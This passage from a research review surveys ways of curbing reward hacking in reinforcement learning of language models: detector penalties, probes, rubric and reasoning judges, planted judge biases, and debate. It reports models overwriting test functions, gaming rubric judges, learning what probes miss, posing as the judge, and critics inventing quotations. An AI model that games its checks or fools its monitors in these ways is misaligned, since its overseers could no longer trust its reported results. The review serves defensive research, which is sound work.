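| Llama, same exams | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, broader questions | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen, same exams | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, broader questions | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |

In three of the four rows, gaming fell without a loss of accuracy. On the broader questions, Llama gamed more and was less accurate, though differences of four or five points could be chance with 200 questions. Tarek and Beheshti attribute the worse results to the wider knowledge these questions require, but the model without penalties was tested on the same questions.

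The same detectors determine the penalties and the reported gaming rates, so a model that learned to phrase its early answers in ways the detectors miss would appear to have stopped giving them. The experiment is also a weak test of the early-answer penalty, because even without the penalties at most 1% of answers gave the answer early, while 13% broke the structure rule.

### Penalising or discarding

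A designer can also discard a flagged output, so that it has no effect on training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared the two approaches in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO, awarding 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The set-up had a deliberate flaw that let a program replace the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, the model found the flaw in every run within about 100 steps, and the trained models exploited it in 79% of their answers.

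The penalty was 3 points, which cancelled the reward for passing. The researchers tried both approaches with five detectors, in three runs each. The first detector was perfect because it ran the real tests, and the next two were copies of it with 10% and 30% of their verdicts, respectively, flipped at random. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the fifth was a language model acting as a judge.

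With the perfect detector, both approaches worked. Gaming stayed at about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with discarding, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the flaw. Across all five detectors, penalties were more reliable. Gaming exceeded 20% in one run with penalties and four with discarding. But at the same detector accuracy, penalties lowered coding performance by 2.3 percentage points more than discarding did, probably because GRPO applies a mistaken penalty to the whole program, including its good parts.

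A detector's accuracy did not predict how well it would prevent gaming. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet none of the three runs penalised using it learned to game. One of the three runs with the 90% accurate detector did. The judge was right about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the gaming, and penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection. When the researchers instead discarded the outputs it flagged, two of three runs learned to game.

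Three runs are too few to settle such comparisons. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the experiment with ten runs per set-up and a harder test, in which the probe had been trained on general examples of deception rather than on this flaw. In most runs with penalties from the probe or a judge, the model still learned to game. Detectors whose errors were random did better than real ones of similar accuracy. In both studies, some models learned to exploit flaws in the detector. When the detector is a probe, Wong, Engels and Nanda recommend discarding flagged outputs rather than penalising them, because penalties teach the model more about what the probe misses.

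### How large a penalty must be

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 programs exploit the flaw, each earning 3.5 points. The other 800 are honest. One in five solves its problem and earns 3.5, and the rest earn 0.5, for an average of 1.1. The detector catches 90% of the gaming (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the honest programs (its false-alarm rate). Gaming stops paying when the penalty exceeds:

penalty = (reward for gaming − reward for honest work) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

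To cancel the average gain from gaming, the penalty must be 2.4 / 0.85, or 2.8 points, when gaming is compared with the average honest program, and 3 / 0.85, or 3.5 points, when it is compared with an honest failure. The higher figure applies to problems that the model cannot solve, because the alternative to gaming is then failure. *Steering RL Training* describes a run in which the penalty was too low. With a 3-point penalty and a 90% detection rate, gaming earned 0.8 points on average and a failed program earned 0.5, so training reinforced the gaming. The paper suggests a penalty of 4 points.

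In the example, after a 4-point penalty, gaming programs average −0.1 points and honest failures average 0.3. The detector flags 180 gaming programs and 40 honest ones. Eight of those 40 solved their problem, but the penalty leaves them with −0.5, less than a failure that escaped the detector.

The rate of gaming does not affect the break-even penalty, but it does affect what share of the penalized programs are honest. If gaming falls to 1%, the detector flags about 59 programs, of which 50 are honest. A penalty that reduces gaming to this level therefore falls mainly on honest programs.

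The 2026 study reports how well its probes recognised gaming on sample programs, which makes it possible to calculate the penalty that each would need:

| Probe | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Penalty to make gaming worse than failing | Average cost to an honest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on this flaw | 92% | about 6% | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Trained on deception, strict threshold | 13% | 1% | 25 | 0.2 |
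| Trained on deception, standard threshold | 51% | 10% | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Trained on deception, low threshold | 88% | 40% | 6.2 | 2.5 |

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points, all too small for the deception probe by this standard. They found that small penalties and strict thresholds did nothing to stop gaming, while larger penalties and lower thresholds suppressed it better. Easier problems also helped, presumably because honest work then earned more reward. Even with no detector, gaming emerged in only 60% of runs on the easiest problems, compared with all runs on the hardest.

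The same example shows why discarding is riskier. The 10% of gaming programs that the detector misses keep their full 3.5 points. When 20% of programs game, 20 gaming programs remain alongside 152 honest solutions, so they make up 12% of the successes that training reinforces. When 80% game, 80 remain alongside 38 honest solutions and make up 68%. Discarding becomes less effective as gaming spreads, whereas a large enough penalty still removes the incentive to game.

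A detector for agent teams would probably catch less gaming. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors. The two strongest with complete results were right about 93% of the time and flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of clean outputs, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. For the four strongest, the hit rate was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on records of agents using tools over many turns. If the hit rate in the example fell from 90% to 65%, the penalty would have to rise from 3.5 to 5 points. Checking more actions would also produce more false alarms. If a detector checked ten actions in a team's run, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it would flag about 40% of honest runs.

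Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested different penalty sizes directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that permitted shortcuts, paying 1 point for passing the visible tests and nothing for failing. They then subtracted λ times a detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1. These are averages over 16 runs for each setting of λ:

| λ | Reward for a shortcut that the detector scores 1 | Cheating, as a share of passes | Honest passes, as a share of attempts |
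|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

An honest failure scores about 0, so a detected shortcut still scores higher when λ is 0.5 and about the same when λ is 1. Even so, cheating fell to zero when training with λ = 1 ran for longer.

Under GRPO, a penalty far above break-even can obscure the difference between honest passes and failures, much as scoring failed attempts at −10 hid the differences between valid ones. This did little harm in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, where honest passes were equally common with λ at 2 and 10 on a similar set of problems. Cheating soon became rare, so few groups would have contained a penalty. But when Wong and colleagues scaled their largest penalty to the probe's score, the model ended up writing almost nothing but incorrect programs in 40% of runs.

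### Multiplying by the detector's confidence

Instead of choosing a number of points to subtract, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, shrink the reward itself. They start with a reward model trained on human preferences and train two systems against each other. The Hacker learns to write answers that the reward model overrates. The Auditor learns to distinguish them from good answers by reading the reward model's internal activations. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it in ordinary training:

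new reward = reward × confidence^γ

Confidence is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, and γ, the exponent applied to it, is 2 or 3. In a sample of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers and exploits almost the same scores, averaging 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's confidence averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. For answers with these values, multiplying the score by the confidence gives rewards of 0.81 and 0.19, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Squaring the confidence first gives 0.72 and 0.04, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

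The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of each kind of answer, but genuine answers still kept about 80% of their reward and exploits only 5% to 7%. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Summary length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
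| Overlap with reference summaries | 22.8 | 24.1 | 25.0 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass new tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

Sycophancy and length returned almost to their starting levels with little or no loss of quality, but gaming in programs remained well above its starting level.

Multiplication scales the penalty with the reward, so an exploit with a high reward loses more than one with a low reward. But it cannot push a positive reward below zero, so an exploit never scores worse than a worthless answer. It would also raise negative rewards, which many reward models produce. For example, if the Auditor's suspicion led to a score of −2 being multiplied by 0.04, the score would rise to −0.08. A separate proposal, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), reconstructs the reward that a model has learned to pursue. It then either subtracts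 the part that comes from gaming or caps it, with a penalty that grows whenever gaming exceeds the cap.

### Penalising only above-average signs

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, use a detector that needs no examples of the exploit. They wrote pairs of sentences, one about taking a shortcut and the other about doing the job properly, and measured how the model's activations differed between them. They then score each output by how far its activations point in the shortcut direction. The score z is the number of standard deviations between an output and the average of its GRPO group. (The paper says it reads the activations at the end of the prompt, but these would be identical for the whole group, so it presumably means the end of the output.)

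Their method, Advantage Modification, changes the reward only if z is above zero, in one of two ways:

additive: new reward = reward − α × z

multiplicative: new reward = reward × (1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)))

The one-sided rule matters because a two-sided rule would add points for below-average scores. With α = 2, a failed program one standard deviation below the average would rise from 0.5 points to 2.5, most of the way to the 3.5 points for a correct program.

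GRPO normalises the rewards after the subtraction, and this order matters too. Suppose one program in a group of four solves the problem and the other three replace the tests. All four earn 3.5, so their advantages are zero. Subtracting 3 points from the three gaming programs after normalisation would discourage gaming, but the real solution's advantage would stay at zero and the model would learn nothing from it. If the subtraction comes first, the rewards are 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the real solution gets an advantage of +1.73.

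Wu and Tang gave models access to their own tests, with the same rewards as in *Steering RL Training*. The table compares the reward for a gaming program at z = 1 with how often Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, gamed after training:

| Form of penalty | Reward for gaming at z = 1 | Gaming after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 99.9% |
| Additive, α = 2 | 1.50 | 64.8% |
| Multiplicative, α = 1 | 0.94 | 84.0% |
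| Multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.62 | 24.9% |

Only the last form pushes this reward below the 0.5 points for an honest failure. Wu and Tang say the multiplicative form has the advantage of concentrating on high-reward outputs, but with α = 1 it did worse than subtraction. Setting α = 2 seems to make the decisive difference because the multiplier is then negative for every z above zero, which turns rewards into losses.

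This also penalizes honest work, because even in a group with no gaming, some correct programs will have above-average scores and lose all their reward. The measured harm was small, however. When the models had no access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of new problems with the multiplicative penalty and 15.2% without it, probably because the false alarms were spread over both good and bad programs. When the models had access, it solved 12.0% with the penalty and 1.2% without it. A penalty based on a general-purpose judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, left gaming at 31.6% and the share of solved problems at 8.1%.

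Because z is measured against the group, programs with below-average scores keep the full 3.5 points even if every program in the group games. This may be one reason that a quarter of Phi-4-mini's programs still gamed.

### Biographies full of unsupported detail

The programming penalties address a faked test result, so they offer little guidance on balancing two real metrics. The medical penalties enforce instructions that a reward for correct answers doesn't cover. Adversarial Reward Auditing comes closer to the problem of raising one metric at the expense of others, because it curbs sycophancy and length, which the reward model scores highly at the expense of accuracy. But that model returns a single number, so there are no separate metrics to compare.

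Wong and colleagues also studied a direct trade between metrics. They trained Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people and scored three qualities from 0 to 1. Detail is the number of factual claims, with full marks for 15. Correctness is the share of claims that an extract from Wikipedia supports, and a language model judges overall quality. In most runs the researchers gave detail twice the weight of the others, then penalised or discarded biographies that a detector flagged as gaming:

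| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| Double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Double weight, first judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| Double weight, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Double weight, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.36 |

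With double weight on detail, the model made about 14 claims per biography, of which the extract supported one or two. Some of the rest may be true, since the extract covers only the start of the Wikipedia article. The first judge made no difference, but a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier subjects together almost eliminated the gaming. The probe failed even after similar changes. It had caught 68% of gaming in a test before training, but only about 30% of the gaming that emerged during training.

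The researchers measure performance with the plain sum, minus a small deduction for overly simple text. This measure ranks the model that piled up unsupported claims above the one trained with equal weights, and the improved judge's model below both. The researchers therefore identify gaming separately, as detail above 0.70 with correctness below 0.20.

Designers who already have both scores could apply that rule as a penalty without training a detector, or reward detail only when correctness is high enough. Here they could also have restored the equal weights, which raised correctness to 0.49, compared with 0.32 with the improved judge.

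## Rubric judges, and debate as a check on them

The score for the biographies combined three qualities. A rubric divides quality into many more criteria, usually written separately for each prompt, and a language model judges an answer against all of them. Designers use rubrics where no program can check the answer, as in medical advice. Each experiment on judges below trains a single model, and in the debate experiment one model learns two opposing roles.

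### From a list of criteria to a reward

In the formula used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge decides whether each criterion applies, and a program works out the reward:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

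A negative weight counts here as a positive amount, which an answer earns by avoiding the fault. For a patient's question about a sprained ankle, a rubric might give 5 points for explaining the treatment, 3 for listing the signs of a fracture, 2 for saying when to see a doctor, and −2 for recommending an unnecessary drug. An answer that explains the treatment, says when to see a doctor, and recommends no drug, but omits the signs of a fracture, scores (5 + 2 + 2) / 12 = 0.75.

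Rubric grading can go wrong in two ways. The judge may credit the answer with listing the signs of a fracture when it only remarks that some sprains are worse than they look, and so raise the reward to 1. Or the answer may meet every criterion but hide the useful advice among ten paragraphs, some of them false. Mahmoud and colleagues call the first problem verifier failure and the second a limitation of the rubric's design. A more accurate judge should reduce the first, but it cannot add criteria missing from the rubric.

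### Credit for criteria that were not met

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. In each domain, they trained it once with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three outside judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. In a test before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

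Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

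A rising share of false credits does not necessarily mean the model was getting better at fooling the judge. If 40 of 100 new credits are false, the share is 40%. If the model later finds fewer real improvements and earns 40 false credits and only 20 genuine ones, the share rises to 67%, though the number of false credits is the same.

HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence of harm. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B it ended at 0.316. (The paper puts the slip at 25% of the earlier gain, but its own table implies 19%.)

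The researchers sorted more than 53,000 false credits into three types, each about a third of the total. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part requirement, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a remark on the right topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might therefore help with either judge.

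The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a different set of answers, averaging the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B, yet the two judges had very different effects in training.

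Because a panel of frontier models is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable the model found those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. But the gap is measured on answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it would not detect a poor rubric.

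### Criteria met by a worse answer

The second failure appeared even with the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
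|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors or other things it should avoid. The model met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, but its score on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It also met 60.4% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, yet the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

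Reweighting the existing criteria would not have exposed the problem. The trained model gained 14.9 percentage points on one kind of criterion and lost 2.0 on the other, so it would still outscore the untrained model unless the second kind had about 88% of the weight. The rubrics seem to have lacked criteria for much of what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria aimed at specific faults but did not test this.

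The prompt for the judges without rubrics still listed the qualities in the table and tied the rating for factual correctness to the number of false claims. An answer three times as long would therefore get a lower rating even if each claim were just as reliable, which may explain much of the decline in factual correctness. When the model met more of the criteria about what to include, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient reading the longer answer would still encounter more false claims.

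A stronger training judge also reduced this second kind of damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the difference could be chance.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly removing about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. In the paper's science experiment with Qwen3-8B, the score from a stronger outside judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Even with dropout, a rubric cannot reward a quality that none of its criteria mention. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes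 repairing defective rubrics before training, which could fill such gaps if the repair process finds them.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's errors the model will exploit, or when it will start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they plant the error themselves:

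reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a fixed layout, a warm closing phrase, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two kinds of task. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score stalled or fell.

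They dated the start of gaming to the step at which two measures had both passed a threshold, namely the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They then gave a detection agent the training logs, with the answers and total rewards but not the separate scores, and asked it to find the same step:

| Task | Planted preference | Start of gaming | Agent's estimate |
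|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm closing | 68 | 75 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 86 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 132 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 383 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 482 |

The model found a preference sooner if the feature already appeared in good answers. During the first 60 steps, the favoured words and warm closings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, so training for quality initially discouraged it. But self-praise did the most damage once the model learned it. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

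Another influence is how often the model produces a feature to begin with. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied existing flaws in several judges. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the starting model produced the exploitable pattern by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where gaming emerged, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Testing the judge alone could therefore lead designers to guard against the wrong flaw. (The researchers had fine-tuned the starting models to produce the patterns more often, because gaming did not emerge within 300 steps otherwise.)

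In CHERRL, the detection agent's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference date in five of the six runs. Its estimate for the fixed layout was 82 steps late, but that habit spread so gradually that its start could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443 under other reasonable thresholds. Simpler monitors, which examined samples from one step at a time, missed the gaming in three runs.

These results do not show that the agent could have raised the alarm at step 75 or 86. It read the logs after training had finished and found the shortcuts by comparing early answers with late ones, which did not yet exist at step 75. All six runs in the test also contained gaming, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms.

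### Checking the judge against a second measure

A simple comparison can sometimes expose a misled judge. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset, using GPT-4o to compare its responses with the correct answers. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA began to climb from about 5% to about 95%.

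Su then searched the responses for the correct answer. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 47 responses (31.3%). The correct answer appeared in 10 of the 150 responses (6.7%) but in only about seven of the 47 that GPT-4o accepted, so about 85% of the accepted responses lacked it. The post's summary wrongly applies the 6.7% to the accepted responses alone. It also doesn't explain why the judge accepted 95% at the peak and only 31.3% in this sample. A text search can miss a paraphrased answer, but the same search found the correct answer in 8.0% of the untrained model's responses, so there was no sign of real improvement.

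The trained model had started to use headings, bullet points and bold text. To test whether this layout swayed the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the untrained model's responses without changing the answers. Their judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that the judge favours structured text, although GPT-4o may also have corrected a few answers. Repeating the search on the reformatted responses would show whether it did.

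Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem since. Only one of the original 16 runs had the problem, so the shorter prompt may have helped less than it seems to have.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses a similar test as a warning system during training. The test changes an output's format while keeping its meaning, then changes its content while keeping the format, and flags the output if the score depends mainly on the format. The full system also tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings. In a summarisation experiment, this correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. The system's warnings came a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed quality decline. About a quarter of the outputs it flagged were not gaming, and it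 missed about a fifth of the outputs that were.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to mislead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this using gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, some with reasoning and some without, and then trained other models to get high scores from those judges.

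Models learned to game every judge that did not reason. Their rewards from these judges approached the maximum, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt didn't prevent it either, though they raised the agreement between a 14-billion-parameter judge and gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement.

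With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found the models had learned to write text that misled gpt-oss-120b as well. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark. The reasoning judges had resisted simple gaming, but high scores from a stronger judge did not mean the answers were good.

Ordinary agreement tests would not have predicted the difference. A 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b less than a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning (85.9 against 87.8). Its advantage depended on training on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, since reasoning judges trained without it were gamed in the ordinary way. Perhaps the successful judges also copied some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so the same outputs misled both.

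This is a reason for caution about all outside judges, including Mahmoud and colleagues' panel. Using models from three companies makes a shared weakness less likely but does not rule it out, so a person still has to read the outputs.

### Giving the solver an opponent

Google DeepMind keeps a weak judge and helps it by giving the solver an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests a protocol in which a solver, Alice, writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic, Bob, writes a short critique of it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct, repeating this eight times. If it judges her answer correct six times, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

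A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge stays fixed. The problems are similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

They measured gaming by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the actual correctness of Alice's answers. Without Bob, the correlation fell steadily while the reward rose, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to sound authoritative and to insert comments posing as the judge or Bob, and the judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. Kenton and colleagues show the correlations as curves and do not reduce them to one figure,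 but they do give the peak accuracies on new problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The improvement is only 2.1 percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the stability. Nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop if the correct answers are unknown.

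The comparison pools three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, which had different word limits or prompts. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, gaming started sooner. Adding a round in which Alice replied to Bob's critique brought accuracy almost back to the level achieved with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round made no difference with the normal judge.

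### What debate costs

Debate training is slower. Only about half of each batch trains Alice's solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. The two roles also share one set of weights, so learning one may interfere with the other.

More seriously, Bob can game the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words, enforced with a penalty, prevented this. But some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may also stop Bob from exposing them.

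Even with the limit, Bob used capital letters and bold text, and quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he also invented quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate some dishonesty because after training they keep only Alice's first answer from the debate. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the truth. Their approach works only if the judge can usually tell a real error from an invented one. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study in which the judge apparently could not. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

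### Would an opponent notice a neglected metric?

The judge in this experiment is told to decide solely on whether Alice's answer is correct. Suppose her solution is correct but three times longer than necessary, and the judge sides with her seven times out of eight whatever Bob says about its length. Bob earns 0.125 with or without the complaint, and making it uses up some of his words, so training doesn't reward him for mentioning length. If the judge ignored its instructions and voted against long solutions, Bob would learn to complain about length, but he would also learn to make any other complaint that worked, fair or not.

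Telling Bob to look for neglected qualities would probably not be enough. The standard prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but his reward depended on defeating Alice, and by the end he rarely conceded.

The experiment itself neglected one metric, the quality of Alice's reasoning, since a correct answer reached by faulty steps should still win. Bob learned to point out skipped steps because these objections persuaded the judge, but Alice still relied on shortcuts late in training. Kenton and colleagues measured only her final answers, so it is unclear whether debate improved her reasoning.

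An opponent would have more reason to raise a neglected quality if the judge had to decide whether the answer was good overall. Bob could then win votes by showing that a medical answer was bloated or missed the point. This would be an advantage over a rubric, whose author must anticipate every fault, because Bob could look for whatever was wrong with the particular answer. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that strong judges can recognise such faults. But the prompt for the judges without rubrics mentioned conciseness and relevance, so it remains unknown whether a judge would give enough weight to a quality that only the opponent had mentioned.

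A broader question also gives Bob more room to mislead. He could present a trivial omission as dangerous, and no answer key would prove him wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring the results with a stronger judge instead of an answer key, but the experiments with reasoning judges show that a model can learn to mislead a stronger judge too. A more informative test would leave one quality, such as conciseness, out of the judge's instructions, train with and without an opponent, and then ask people to rate that quality.

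Some kinds of neglect do not show in a single output. A debate opponent that examined one data-science task at a time would be no more able than a coach without memory to notice that regression tasks were getting higher scores than classification tasks.
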